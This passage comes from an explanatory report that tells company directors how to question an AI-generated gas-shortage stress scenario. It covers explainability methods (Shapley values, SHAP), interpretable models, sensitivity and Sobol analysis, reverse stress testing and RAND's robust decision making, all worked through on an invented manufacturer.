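Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also separate explainability, which concerns why a model gave an output, from interpretability, which concerns how its inner workings produced it. They note that the American standards body NIST reverses the two meanings, so a director who hears either word from a supplier should probably ask what it means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that explainability is a matter of degree, and that a supervisor's verdict on whether a model is explainable may well be "yes, to a certain extent".

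### What to explain, and to whom

"Explain the model" can mean at least four different requests, and a director does not need an equally detailed answer to all of them.

| Question | Answer for the invented manufacturer's gas scenario | Who needs the detail |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work in general? | A language model generates text from a prompt, and a spreadsheet turns two of its figures into a loss | Specialists who check the model |
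| Why did it give this result? | Lost days account for £12m of the loss and dearer energy for £4.5m | Directors and the managers who will act |
| What would have changed the result? | With the energy figures unchanged, 52 lost days would break the covenant | Directors |
| Where should nobody use it? | For shortages long enough to drive supermarkets to other suppliers, which the formula ignores | Directors and specialists |

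The American agencies call an explanation of how a model works in general "global" explainability, and an explanation of a single result "local". According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and regulators care more about the global kind, and customers about the local kind. Directors don't fit neatly into either group, because they make the decision themselves, which a loan applicant doesn't, but have only an evening to read the paper, less time than a validator has. IAIS suggests fitting the explanation to its audience, with plain words and perhaps pictures for consumers and technical records for auditors. A director could reasonably ask for some of the auditor's technical content, written in the plain language used for consumers.

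Papers to committees often omit the limits on a model's use. For statistical models, the Prudential Regulation Authority uses "operating boundaries" to mean the range of data from which the modellers estimated the model's settings. It tells banks to assume the risk is higher when they use a model outside that range, such as in stressed economic conditions. A statistical generator will therefore often be outside its boundaries when the committee wants to use it. Banks usually cannot set such boundaries for a commercial language model, because the supplier rarely discloses the data the model learned from.

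### How people explain things to each other

Most directors couldn't follow a complete explanation of a model, and research on everyday explanation suggests that they wouldn't want one. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, even though the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

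Miller found that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. He calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut. It doesn't help when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

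The same holds for the 30 lost days. A director might mean "Why 30 instead of the ten I expected?", "Why 30 here, when a competitor lost 12 in the last shortage?" or "Why 30 this year, when last year's paper had 12?" The first answer concerns the prompt, the second the factory and the third the change of method. A risk manager who doesn't know which question the director has in mind will probably answer the wrong one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommends contrasting the model's reasoning with the decision-maker's own, so that the explanation addresses the gap in the decision-maker's reasoning. A risk manager can do this by asking directors what figure they expect before completing the committee's paper.

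People also explain an event by picking one or two of its many causes, and Miller warns that their choice is biased. They prefer causes to statistics, so they find "one pipeline feeds the whole site" more satisfying than "this happens in 3% of winters". Because explanation is a kind of conversation, the explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes.

Put together, these findings suggest something quite short for the invented manufacturer, assuming that last year's paper did have 12 lost days:

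*Last year we assumed 12 lost days. This year the figure is 30, because we asked an AI system for a "severe" shortage without giving a range, and 30 is what it returned. The change adds £7.2m to the loss. The figure assumes that we have no back-up fuel.*

Any director can follow this explanation, and most would be alarmed by it. Directors have a strong reason to demand explanations, because an honest one sometimes reveals that there was no good reason for a number.

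Philosophers still argue about the theory. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for such explanations even if it were. The paper still favours contrastive explanations for AI because explaining one case is easier than explaining a whole model. Boards face a more serious difficulty, because Miller's review describes what people find satisfying, and a satisfying explanation can support a bad decision. A committee still needs the 3%, however dull it is. Miller also notes that an explainer may want the listener's trust, as managers do when they want a paper approved, and that a convincing but less likely explanation can then serve the explainer better than the true one.

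### Dividing a loss between its causes

When a model has a short list of numerical inputs, Shapley values can show exactly how much each input contributed to a result. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the gains of a joint effort among the people who took part.

Suppose management prepares a harsher gas scenario for the invented manufacturer. The energy price rise goes from 60% to 150%. The unhedged share goes from 50% to 90%, because a supplier that had sold the company gas ahead fails to deliver. The 30 lost days stay as they were. The energy part of the loss rises from £4.5m to

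£15m × 150% × 90% = £20.25m,

which adds £15.75m. The total loss is now £32.25m, and operating profit drops to £7.75m, well below the £15m in the covenant. A director asks how much of the extra £15.75m comes from the price and how much from the lost hedging.

The formula multiplies the two inputs together, so the amount attributed to each depends on which changes first. If the price changes first, it adds £15m × 90% × 50% = £6.75m, because half of the gas is still hedged. The loss of hedging then adds £15m × 150% × 40% = £9.00m. In the opposite order, the loss of hedging adds £3.60m and the price adds £12.15m. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley method averages the two amounts for each input.

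| Order of change | Due to price | Due to hedging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | £6.75m | £9.00m | £15.75m |
| Hedging first | £12.15m | £3.60m | £15.75m |
| Average (Shapley value) | £9.45m | £6.30m | £15.75m |

With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order, of which there are six for three inputs and 24 for four. The method is attractive because the contributions always add up to the total change, two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same credit, and an input that makes no difference gets none.

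SHAP, a software technique, applies the idea to AI models. British financial firms use SHAP and simpler measures of how much each input matters more than any other explanation methods, according to the survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. A related technique, LIME, slightly changes the inputs for one case, observes how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model that approximates the original near that case.

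The invented committee learns from the table that price accounts for 60% of the increase and hedging for 40%. This is useful because the company can change its hedging but not the gas price. But if the price rises by 150%, keeping the hedges in place reduces the loss by £9.00m, not by the "£6.30m due to hedging" that a director might read as their value, and the invented manufacturer keeps its covenant with £1.75m to spare. The covenant breaks only if the price rises and the hedges do not hold. This is probably the most important fact about the harsher scenario, and an average over orders conceals it.

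The split also depends on the starting point. If the loss is measured from a normal winter with no price rise and half the gas hedged, hedging accounts for £4.50m of a £20.25m loss, or 22% instead of 40%, even though the scenario and formula are the same. A manager who didn't want the committee to dwell on hedging could choose that starting point without saying anything false.

Shapley values also don't show whether a 150% price rise is believable, or whether the formula should have included lost customers. Miller would call the table causal attribution, which he regards as the easier part of explaining. Someone still has to pick out the cause that matters and compare it with what the director expected.

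### Explaining a language model

The spreadsheet suits this method because anybody can set one input back to its old value and leave the others alone. A prompt has no fixed list of inputs. An analyst could treat each word, sentence or attached document as an input, and the answers would differ depending on the choice. Removing one sentence may also change the meaning of the next. The number of ways to keep or remove sentences grows quickly too, and a prompt of 20 sentences has more than a million.

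Another problem is that the same prompt can produce different answers, because a language model chooses each next word partly at random. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that Shapley's guarantees can then fail, so the contributions may not add up and two equally important parts of a prompt may get unequal credit. Storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it restores the guarantees. However, the contributions then explain only that set of answers, and another set might give different contributions.

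*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more optimistic. It proves that one version, which compares each input with a fixed baseline, keeps a set of properties that match financial intuition when applied to language models that make predictions from text. It argues that this helps firms to manage model risk, but acknowledges the computing burden as a limitation. A prediction is much easier to explain than a two-page story about a pipeline. Still, an analyst could adapt the idea by treating four parts of the gas prompt as inputs, such as the hazard, the word "severe", the company facts and the news headlines, and the number of lost days as the output. Running each of the 16 combinations 20 times would take 320 requests and give a rough idea of which part of the prompt produced the 30 lost days.

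What suppliers and risk teams can more readily offer a committee is paperwork, of three sorts.

An analyst can ask the model to write out why it chose 30 days, and the answer may be that repairs to a damaged pipeline take about a month. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that such reasoning can look human without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking a result is good, whether or not those grounds produced it. The sentence about repairs may fail as an explanation of the model and still be a helpful justification, because the invented company can check it by phoning the pipeline operator. For a scenario, that check might be more useful than any amount of insight into the model.

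Some systems retrieve documents and tell the model to base its answer on them, so the paper can cite a source for each figure. The risk manager then has to check that each source exists and supports the figure. A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government contained invented references, which shows why both checks matter.

**Logs.** A log records the prompt, the attached documents, the model's name and version, the date, the rejected drafts and any later edits. It shows what people asked for, which matters because the prompt largely set the severity in Soleimani's experiment, but it can't explain what went on inside the model. The committee could also use it to tell if next year's scenario differed only because the supplier had updated the model. If directors can have only one of the three, the log is the best choice because it is a record of what happened rather than an account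 written afterwards.

Researchers have also begun to study how the models work internally. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that partly traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, turned a prompt into a response. This may eventually give specialists faithful explanations, but nobody could present such a trace to a risk committee today.

### Objections within the case for explanation

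Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the methods they recommend. An explanation may misstate what the model did. A small change in the data may produce a very different explanation. An explanation may hold for one group of cases and fail for others, and there is no accepted measure of whether it is correct or complete. The worst problem for a board is that a false explanation can look plausible. They cite experiments by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who manipulated explanations of opaque models to mislead readers, and work by Bordt and colleagues, who argue that after-the-fact explanations fail when the explainer and the listener have opposing interests.

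They would still require explanation, but would set a higher standard for a model with serious consequences than for one that tidies up meeting notes. They would also ask for several explanation methods instead of one. The invented manufacturer could require little explanation if it uses the gas scenario to start a discussion, but a great deal if it uses the scenario to set the size of the credit line.

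The institute would allow an exception for a model that falls a little short of the standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the firm adds safeguards. These include repeated tests of whether its outputs stay consistent, monitoring, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. The exception makes sense for a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank eventually learns who defaulted. But the gas shortage will probably never occur as described, so nobody can show that a language model's version is better than one from the company's own engineers. An AI-generated scenario would therefore struggle to meet the institute's conditions for an exception. Human oversight is also an awkward substitute for explanation, because the explanation was meant to make oversight possible.

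The remaining reply is to use simpler models. IAIS suggests that insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional calculations. The second option would suit the invented manufacturer. Its engineers would estimate the lost days, then use the language model to look for anything they might have overlooked.

### Models that are understandable by design

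Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to explain opaque models. For important decisions, she would instead use a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

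Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its workings are a trade secret. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the same omission at once in the three rules.

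Rudin calls it a myth that understandable models must be less accurate, at least for orderly data with meaningful categories. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find faulty data and false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than a cleverer method would have. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly disagree, because they think advanced models often predict better but are harder to explain. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an understandable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require firms that introduce opaque models to report how well understandable ones perform.

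Her evidence concerns predictions that somebody can later check, and it comes from before language models wrote scenarios. No three-rule model will produce a story about a damaged pipeline. But a committee acts mostly on the numbers, and there her advice is easy to follow. The invented manufacturer's loss model is already a formula that fits on one line. The 30 lost days could come from another:

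lost days = days of rationing + days to restart the ovens − days of back-up fuel.

With 25 days of rationing, five days to restart and no back-up fuel, the answer is again 30 days. The language model can still write the story and propose causes of rationing that nobody had thought of. But directors can now ask the energy manager about the 25 days and the plant manager about the five, and they can see from the zero for back-up fuel what a tank of fuel oil would be worth.

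## The view that directors should test the assumptions

The invented manufacturer's loss comes from a formula with a few inputs. Any director who has the spreadsheet can change the 30 lost days to 50 and see the new loss, without knowing how a language model works. Some people think this is the right way to challenge an AI-generated scenario. They want management to list the assumptions behind a result and show how much the result changes when each one changes, a method statisticians call sensitivity analysis.

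Their argument starts from the point made in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* that users can rarely verify that a model is realistic and mostly see only whether it looks plausible. Language models are very good at producing output that looks plausible. But a plant manager can dispute "30 lost days" regardless of who or what came up with it, because it is a claim about the factory. The committee hardly needs to know why the model wrote 30 if the company could survive 50 lost days, and if 32 would put the company in trouble, no explanation of how the model works would make 30 a safe number to plan around.

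*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto by 22 researchers in *Nature*, argues that anyone who turns to a model for insight should demand an analysis of its uncertainty and sensitivity. It was written with epidemic models in mind. One had predicted 510,000 British deaths from COVID-19 if the government did nothing, a figure that looks exact to the nearest ten thousand. When the modellers varied a single input, the answer ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. The £16.5m figure for the invented manufacturer also looks more precise than it is.

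### Finding the assumptions

Directors can test only the assumptions they know about, and a fluent scenario contains many that nobody wrote down. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) recommends "assumption hunting" and describes its use on a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year. De Jong and colleagues found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of them unstated in the original report. A workshop that included experts from the institute responsible then ranked them by their likely effect on the estimate. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked highest. The most troublesome assumptions were in figures the institute had taken from other disciplines rather than in its own calculation.

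The invented manufacturer received its figure of 30 lost days in much the same way, as a finished number from outside. Saltelli and colleagues would most closely scrutinise assumptions that have a weak basis and a strong effect on the result. They grade the basis on a scale from direct measurement of a large sample down to "crude speculation". Suppose the manufacturer's plant manager, energy manager and treasurer agree on a believable range for each of three inputs.

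| Assumption | Value in the paper | Basis | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost production days | 30 | Language model, no source | 15 to 60 |
| Rise in energy price | 60% | Language model, no source | 30% to 150% |
| Unhedged share of energy | 50% | Company's contracts | 30% to 90% |
| Profit per lost day | £0.4m | Company's accounts | Not varied |
| Annual energy bill | £15m | Company's accounts | Not varied |
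| The two shocks simply add up | Yes | Finance team's choice | Not varied |

The unhedged share has a wide range despite its good basis, because the gas supplier might default.

Banks have a more systematic way of finding the assumptions in a scenario. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview on Risk.net, Patrick Naim of the risk-modelling firm Elseware describes splitting each operational-risk scenario, such as a cyber attack or a fraud, into three parts. Exposure is what the event could hit, such as people, systems or products. Occurrence is the probability that the event happens. Impact is the cost when it hits one of those things. Nedim Baruh, who runs operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase, recalls that experts used to sit in a room and estimate how bad the loss would be. Their opinion was no longer enough once the bank's reviewers began asking what would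 drive a billion-dollar loss.

In the gas scenario, the exposure is the invented manufacturer's production, the occurrence is the chance of rationing in any one winter, and the impact is the lost profit and dearer energy. The paper gives no probability, so the committee can't tell whether £16.5m is a once-in-a-career loss or one to expect every few years. If rationing came one winter in 20, the average cost would be £16.5m ÷ 20, or about £0.8m a year. The committee could compare that figure with an insurance premium, but couldn't use it to assess the loan covenant. The formula also assumes that a shortage stops the whole company. If a quarter of production had its own gas connection and kept running, the lost-days part would fall from £12m to £9m.

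Naim says the unit of exposure is hard to choose because each unit has to be something an event could hit on its own. Counting four production lines as four exposures would be a mistake if one pipeline feeds them all. He also warns against false precision and would settle for the right order of magnitude. He sells this kind of modelling, and the interview includes no test of whether it improves decisions, but a director can ask for the three parts without buying anything.

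### One assumption at a time

Most people begin by moving one input across its range and leaving the rest alone. For the lowest and highest numbers of lost days, the invented manufacturer's loss is

(15 × £0.4m) + £4.5m = £10.5m and (60 × £0.4m) + £4.5m = £28.5m.

The other two inputs affect only the energy part, so the £12m for lost days stays put.

| Input changed | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Breaks the covenant? |
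|---|---|---|---|
| Lost days, 15 to 60 | £10.5m | £28.5m | Yes, near the top |
| Price rise, 30% to 150% | £14.25m | £23.25m | No |
| Unhedged share, 30% to 90% | £14.7m | £20.1m | No |

Consultants usually draw this as a tornado chart, with one horizontal bar per input and the longest at the top. The chart is easy to read, and it shows the committee that only lost days can push the loss past the covenant's £25m limit.

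That conclusion is wrong. The harsher scenario used to illustrate Shapley values, with a price rise of 150% and 90% of the energy unhedged, breaks the covenant with a loss of £32.25m, even though lost days stay at 30. The chart doesn't show this, partly because it never combines two adverse changes. Adding the two separate increases in loss to the £16.5m already gives £26.85m. The remaining £5.4m comes from what statisticians call an interaction, in which the formula multiplies price by hedging, so each makes the other's effect worse.

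Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), use a geometric argument from *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* to explain the weakness of changing one input at a time. Three uncertain inputs form a cube in which every point is one combination of values. Someone who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where several things go wrong together. All the points tested lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube with three inputs, but the equivalent ball with ten inputs fills only 0.25% of the space.

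Testing one input at a time works when a model only adds up its inputs and the user remembers to add up the separate effects. Few models are that simple. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and judged that 42% had failed to explore the inputs properly. In business, management and accounting, only about a fifth of the papers changed inputs together, though that sample had at most 20 papers. One-at-a-time testing persists partly because it is intuitive, since everybody knows what caused a change in the result when only one input has changed.

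### Everything at once

The alternative is to vary all the uncertain inputs together and look at the whole spread of results. For the invented manufacturer, the best combination of inputs within their ranges gives a cost of £7.35m and the worst gives £44.25m. Saltelli and colleagues report in the manifesto that this often reveals far more uncertainty than the modellers had admitted. When three of them did it for forecasts of how much farmland will need irrigation, the results differed more than fivefold.

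A range that wide is hard to use without knowing what lies inside it. The simplest starting point is to treat every value in each range as equally likely and the three inputs as independent, so that a high value of one says nothing about the others. The average loss is then the formula applied to the midpoints:

(37.5 × £0.4m) + (£15m × 90% × 60%) = £15m + £8.1m = £23.1m.

That is £6.6m above the AI's headline figure and leaves only £1.9m of headroom. The headline figure is lower because all three of its inputs are below the middle of their ranges. £16.5m could still be right if the managers set the upper ends of those ranges too high, but they would now have to say that they had.

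The lost-days part is spread evenly between £6m and £24m, a range of £18m. If the energy part costs E (in millions), the covenant breaks whenever the lost-days part exceeds 25 − E, which happens over (E − 1) ÷ 18 of its range. E averages 8.1, so about 39% of combinations (7.1 ÷ 18) break the covenant in a scenario that the summary paper called "severe but manageable".

The next question is which input is responsible for the spread. Variance-based methods answer it with Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. An input's first-order Sobol index is

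S = V(average loss when the input is fixed) ÷ V(loss).

To calculate the top line for lost days, an analyst fixes them at 15 and averages the loss over all prices and hedging shares. The analyst repeats this for each whole number up to 60, then measures how much the averages vary. Saltelli and colleagues describe the index as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that input were known exactly.

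The formula for the invented manufacturer is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each set of averages is spread evenly, so its variance is its width squared, divided by 12.

| Input | Average loss, lowest to highest | Width | Width² ÷ 12 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost days | £14.1m to £32.1m | 18.0 | 27.00 | 62.8% |
| Price rise | £17.7m to £28.5m | 10.8 | 9.72 | 22.6% |
| Unhedged share | £19.05m to £27.15m | 8.1 | 5.47 | 12.7% |
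| Interaction of price and hedging | | | 0.81 | 1.9% |
| Total | | | 43.00 | 100% |

The total comes from a separate calculation. The lost-days part contributes 27.00. The energy part contributes 15² × (0.93 × 0.39 − 0.54²) = 16.00, where 0.93 and 0.39 are the averages of the squared price rise and the squared unhedged share, and 0.54 is the average price rise multiplied by the average unhedged share. Price and hedging separately account for 15.19 of the 16.00, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.81.

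Shapley values divide one loss between its causes, whereas these shares describe the whole range of possible losses, so the committee can use them to see where better information would help most. If the plant manager could establish the number of lost days, the typical distance of the loss from its average (the square root of the variance) would drop from £6.6m to £4.0m. Establishing the hedged share would barely reduce it. The committee would therefore learn more from an afternoon with the plant manager than from an afternoon with the gas contracts, although the contracts are easier to audit. Saltelli and colleagues mention a Dutch word, "lampposting", for the common mistake of studying whatever is easiest to examine, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

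A committee should still consider the interaction even though its Sobol index is only 1.9%, because the index is an average over the whole cube and a covenant is breached in only one part of it. In the corner with 150% and 90%, the interaction adds £5.4m to the combined cost of the two separate increases.

### Working back from a broken covenant

A reverse stress test starts with the failure and looks for whatever would cause it. The invented manufacturer fails when its loss exceeds £25m. With the energy part at £4.5m, the number of lost days that would do this is

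(£25m − £4.5m) ÷ £0.4m = 51.25 days.

The price rise would have to reach 173% to break the covenant on its own, which is outside the range. The unhedged share cannot break it alone, because it would have to be 144%. Smaller changes can break it in combination. With 40 lost days, a price rise of 100% and 60% of the energy unhedged, the loss is exactly £25m (£16m + £9m), and none of those three figures is close to its limit.

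This may be the most useful calculation for a non-technical director. People who have run factories can sensibly discuss whether the company could lose 52 days, or 40 in a winter when gas doubles in price. The calculation does not use the AI's figure of 30, which only an engineer could check, if anyone can, so the committee does not have to trust the AI's estimate of severity.

Bank supervisors have adopted the approach on a large scale. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 banks started from the same outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in the CET1 ratio (a bank's highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets). Banking sectors in past European crises had typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year, so the target was severe but plausible. Each bank chose the geopolitical events most relevant to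 its business, traced how they would cause the loss and said how it would respond. It could not count on government support beyond what governments had already approved.

The stories varied widely. Many involved wars, sanctions, broken supply chains or cyber attacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. ECB Banking Supervision concluded that most banks had turned their stories into losses in a sensible way, but it also found weaknesses that anyone reading a scenario paper can learn from. At some banks the losses didn't fit the story, or had no clear connection with the loans most exposed to it. In a few cases an indicator moved in an unexpected direction, as when loan losses fell during a crisis.

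A reassuring result from a reverse test can mean that the model leaves something out. Some banks needed far bigger shocks than others to reach the target. Those banks may have been unusually safe, or their loss models may have responded too weakly to bad news, and the second possibility concerned the supervisors. The invented manufacturer's limit of 51.25 days may likewise be too high, because the formula ignores lost customers. If supermarkets ordered less for the rest of the year and that cut profit by £4m, the limit would fall to (£25m − £4.5m − £4m) ÷ £0.4m = 41.25 days.

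The banks' rescue plans were the other weak point. In their submissions, 59% of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends and similar payouts, and 40% planned to sell portfolios or other assets. Each plan looked reasonable on its own, but asset sales raise less money when many banks are selling. If the invented company's paper says that management would hire oil-fired boilers in January, a director should ask who else would be trying to hire them. The exercise could not show whether the banks' scenarios were realistic, and it was not meant to. Supervisors use the results in their discussions with each bank, and poor work may affect how much capital a bank has to hold.

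### Testing plans instead of forecasts

A committee that knows what would make the company fail still has to decide what to do. Robust decision making, a method from the American research organisation RAND, tests plans the way sensitivity analysis tests numbers. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis backwards. Analysts usually agree on a forecast and then pick the best plan for it. RAND's analysts start with a plan, run it through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then improve the plan and run it again.

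The main example is a water agency in southern California that had drawn up a 25-year plan without considering climate change. The analysts ran the plan through 200 possible futures, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency had expected. Testing the factors one at a time would not have revealed this. The agency decided to expand water recycling and storage immediately and to check its supplies every five years, with further measures ready in case they fell short. With these changes, the number of failures dropped from 120 to 25.

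The invented manufacturer can do the same with its cube of combinations. Suppose it could spread its gas purchases over several suppliers to keep the unhedged share between 30% and 50%, or store enough back-up fuel to avoid losing ten production days.

| Plan | Combinations that break the covenant |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 39% |
| Spread gas purchases | 24% |
| Ten days of back-up fuel | 19% |
| Both | 6% |

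These are shares of the combinations within the agreed ranges, not probabilities, and the table leaves out what each plan costs. It can still help the committee decide, because directors who disagree about whether the next shortage will last 20 days or 50 can agree that the fuel tank helps in either case. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) recommends the method for "deep uncertainty", where the people involved don't know or can't agree how actions lead to consequences or how likely those consequences are. In an AI-written gas shortage, both the consequences of actions and their likelihood are uncertain in this way.

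The method takes effort. RAND built a computer model for the water agency and held workshops with its managers and constituents. An analyst can apply the method to a one-line formula in a morning, but a company with hundreds of products and sites would need a process closer to RAND's.

### Treating the AI as one more assumption

The choice of prompt and model is also an assumption, and an analyst can vary it like any other. The analyst can easily reword the prompt without changing its meaning, run the same prompt again, use a different company's model, or remove the instruction about severity. The last change is the most important to insist on, because Soleimani's recessions became milder when the prompts no longer specified their size.

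The warning about changing one thing at a time applies here too, because the effect of a word can depend on the model. Suppose that deleting "severe" cuts the average number of lost days by 14 in one model and by three in another. An analyst who tested only the first model would put the effect of the word at 14 × £0.4m = £5.6m, when on the second it is £1.2m. Testing every combination of four wordings, two models, and "severe" present or absent, with five repeats of each, takes 80 requests, which a simple script can send quickly. The committee needs only the spread of lost days and a note of which change had the largest effect.

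The spread shows how much the AI's output varies, not how uncertain the gas supply is. A model could return 30 days every time without any evidence for that figure, and two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. A narrow spread is therefore little reason to accept the figure, though a wide one is a good reason to reject it. The 15-to-60 range has to come from another source, such as records of past shortages or the people who would restart the ovens.

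Naim thinks that asking an AI to put numbers on a scenario directly is unstable, so in *Industrialising the challenge process* he proposes that people make the estimate and the AI search for evidence against it. His example is an estimated 5% chance of a cyber attack that disrupts services for more than four hours. If a survey counts hundreds of attacks, somebody has to check how many lasted that long before treating it as evidence against the estimate. The system was still a research project at the time of the interview. For the invented manufacturer, an AI could look for factory shutdowns that lasted longer than 60 days, and the plant manager could judge whether those factories were comparable.

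### Ranges, gaps and charts

The main objection is that the ranges are opinions too. If the managers had set the upper limit for lost days at 45 instead of 60, the worst one-at-a-time result for lost days would have been £22.5m, and the tornado chart would have shown no breach. The share of variance due to lost days would have fallen from 63% to 43%. Nobody would have had to lie, and a committee looking at the finished chart could not have seen that the choice of 45 was the reason it showed no breach.

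Managers have a motive to choose narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's view that people avoid thorough sensitivity analysis because it exposes how uncertain their results are. An honest range of inputs may produce results so varied that the client gets no answer, which tempts modellers to "massage" the inputs. In the 2012 paper, Saltelli and colleagues also quote Leamer's test that the range of assumptions must be wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. The claim that the invented manufacturer keeps its covenant fails that test, because a credible range of inputs produces both outcomes.

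A range given in good faith can also be badly wrong. American officials assessed a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain with a model made of 286 smaller ones, which assumed that water would seep down through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then investigators found traces of atomic bomb tests at the depth of the store, which meant that water was travelling about three metres a year. According to *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, the modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. Any sensitivity analysis within the original range would have given false reassurance.

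Supporters of testing reply that a range is at least a visible opinion. A director with no knowledge of AI can ask who chose 45, what the longest shortage on record was, and what happens at 60. The reverse test partly avoids the problem, because its figure of 51.25 days depends on the formula rather than on anyone's range. This reply seems good, but it works only if directors see the ranges and where they came from, and summary papers tend to leave both out.

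The calculation also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which is probably false. A long shortage would raise the price of gas and make a supplier more likely to default. Gil (2025), in *How to Make Stress Tests More Constructive and Informative*, gives a banking example from her company's scenario software. In calm markets, interest rates and inflation had little influence on losses from consumer loans, but in the worst 1% of outcomes they were closely linked to the losses. If the invented manufacturer's three inputs rose and fell in perfect step, the average loss would rise from £23.1m to £24.0m, and the share of combinations that break the covenant would rise from 39% to 45%. The difference is modest here, but it means that assuming independence understates the risk. An analyst can check this by also running the calculation with the inputs linked.

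Charts can mislead even when the numbers behind them are sound. Many tornado charts move every input by the same percentage. If each input moves 20% either way, the invented manufacturer's loss ranges from £14.1m to £18.9m when lost days change, and from £15.6m to £17.4m when either price or hedging changes. Nothing on the chart comes near £25m. But equal percentages make no sense here, because the treasurer knows the hedged share fairly well and nobody knows the number of lost days. The manifesto criticises a World Health Organization estimate of COVID-19 deaths in Africa for applying an arbitrary 10% increase to ten inputs "as if they were truly equally uncertain". A director can guard against this by asking for the actual ranges on the chart, a line at the covenant and at least one bar in which two inputs move together.

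The hardest assumptions to test are those nobody has noticed. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government bodies calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied that compensation from 0% to 100%, along with 16 other figures, and found that the guarantee saved money over most of that range, reversing the official answer. A sensitivity analysis of the original calculation would have missed this because compensation was not listed as an input.

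Sensitivity auditing is meant to address this by examining the people and choices around a model as well as its numbers. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven rules, which are fairly easy to apply to the invented manufacturer's gas paper.

| Rule | What a director could do with the gas paper |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Ask whether "£16.5m" makes a guess about lost days look like a measurement |
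| Hunt for assumptions | Ask what has to be true for the ovens to restart and the supermarkets to return |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Ask whether anyone narrowed a range to get a clearer answer |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Test the lost days before the bank does |
| Aim for transparency | Get the prompt, the ranges and the spreadsheet, not only the summary |
| Do the right sums | Ask who else loses, such as staff without shifts or small suppliers without orders |
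| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Have all the inputs change together |

None of these steps requires knowledge of AI, but they do require people who are willing to use them. Saltelli and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to prove that an analysis has covered every source of uncertainty, so they want outsiders with different knowledge to take part. They also mention a study of the costs of a nuclear accident in which a search found 30 steps and assumptions, after which the people consulted largely rejected the model as a guide to policy. A risk committee might reject its gas scenario too, and might be right to. But varying the formula's existing inputs will not add the missing one for lost customers. Somebody who knows the supermarkets has to raise it, which is why some companies organise disagreement instead of waiting for it.

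## The view that directors should organise disagreement

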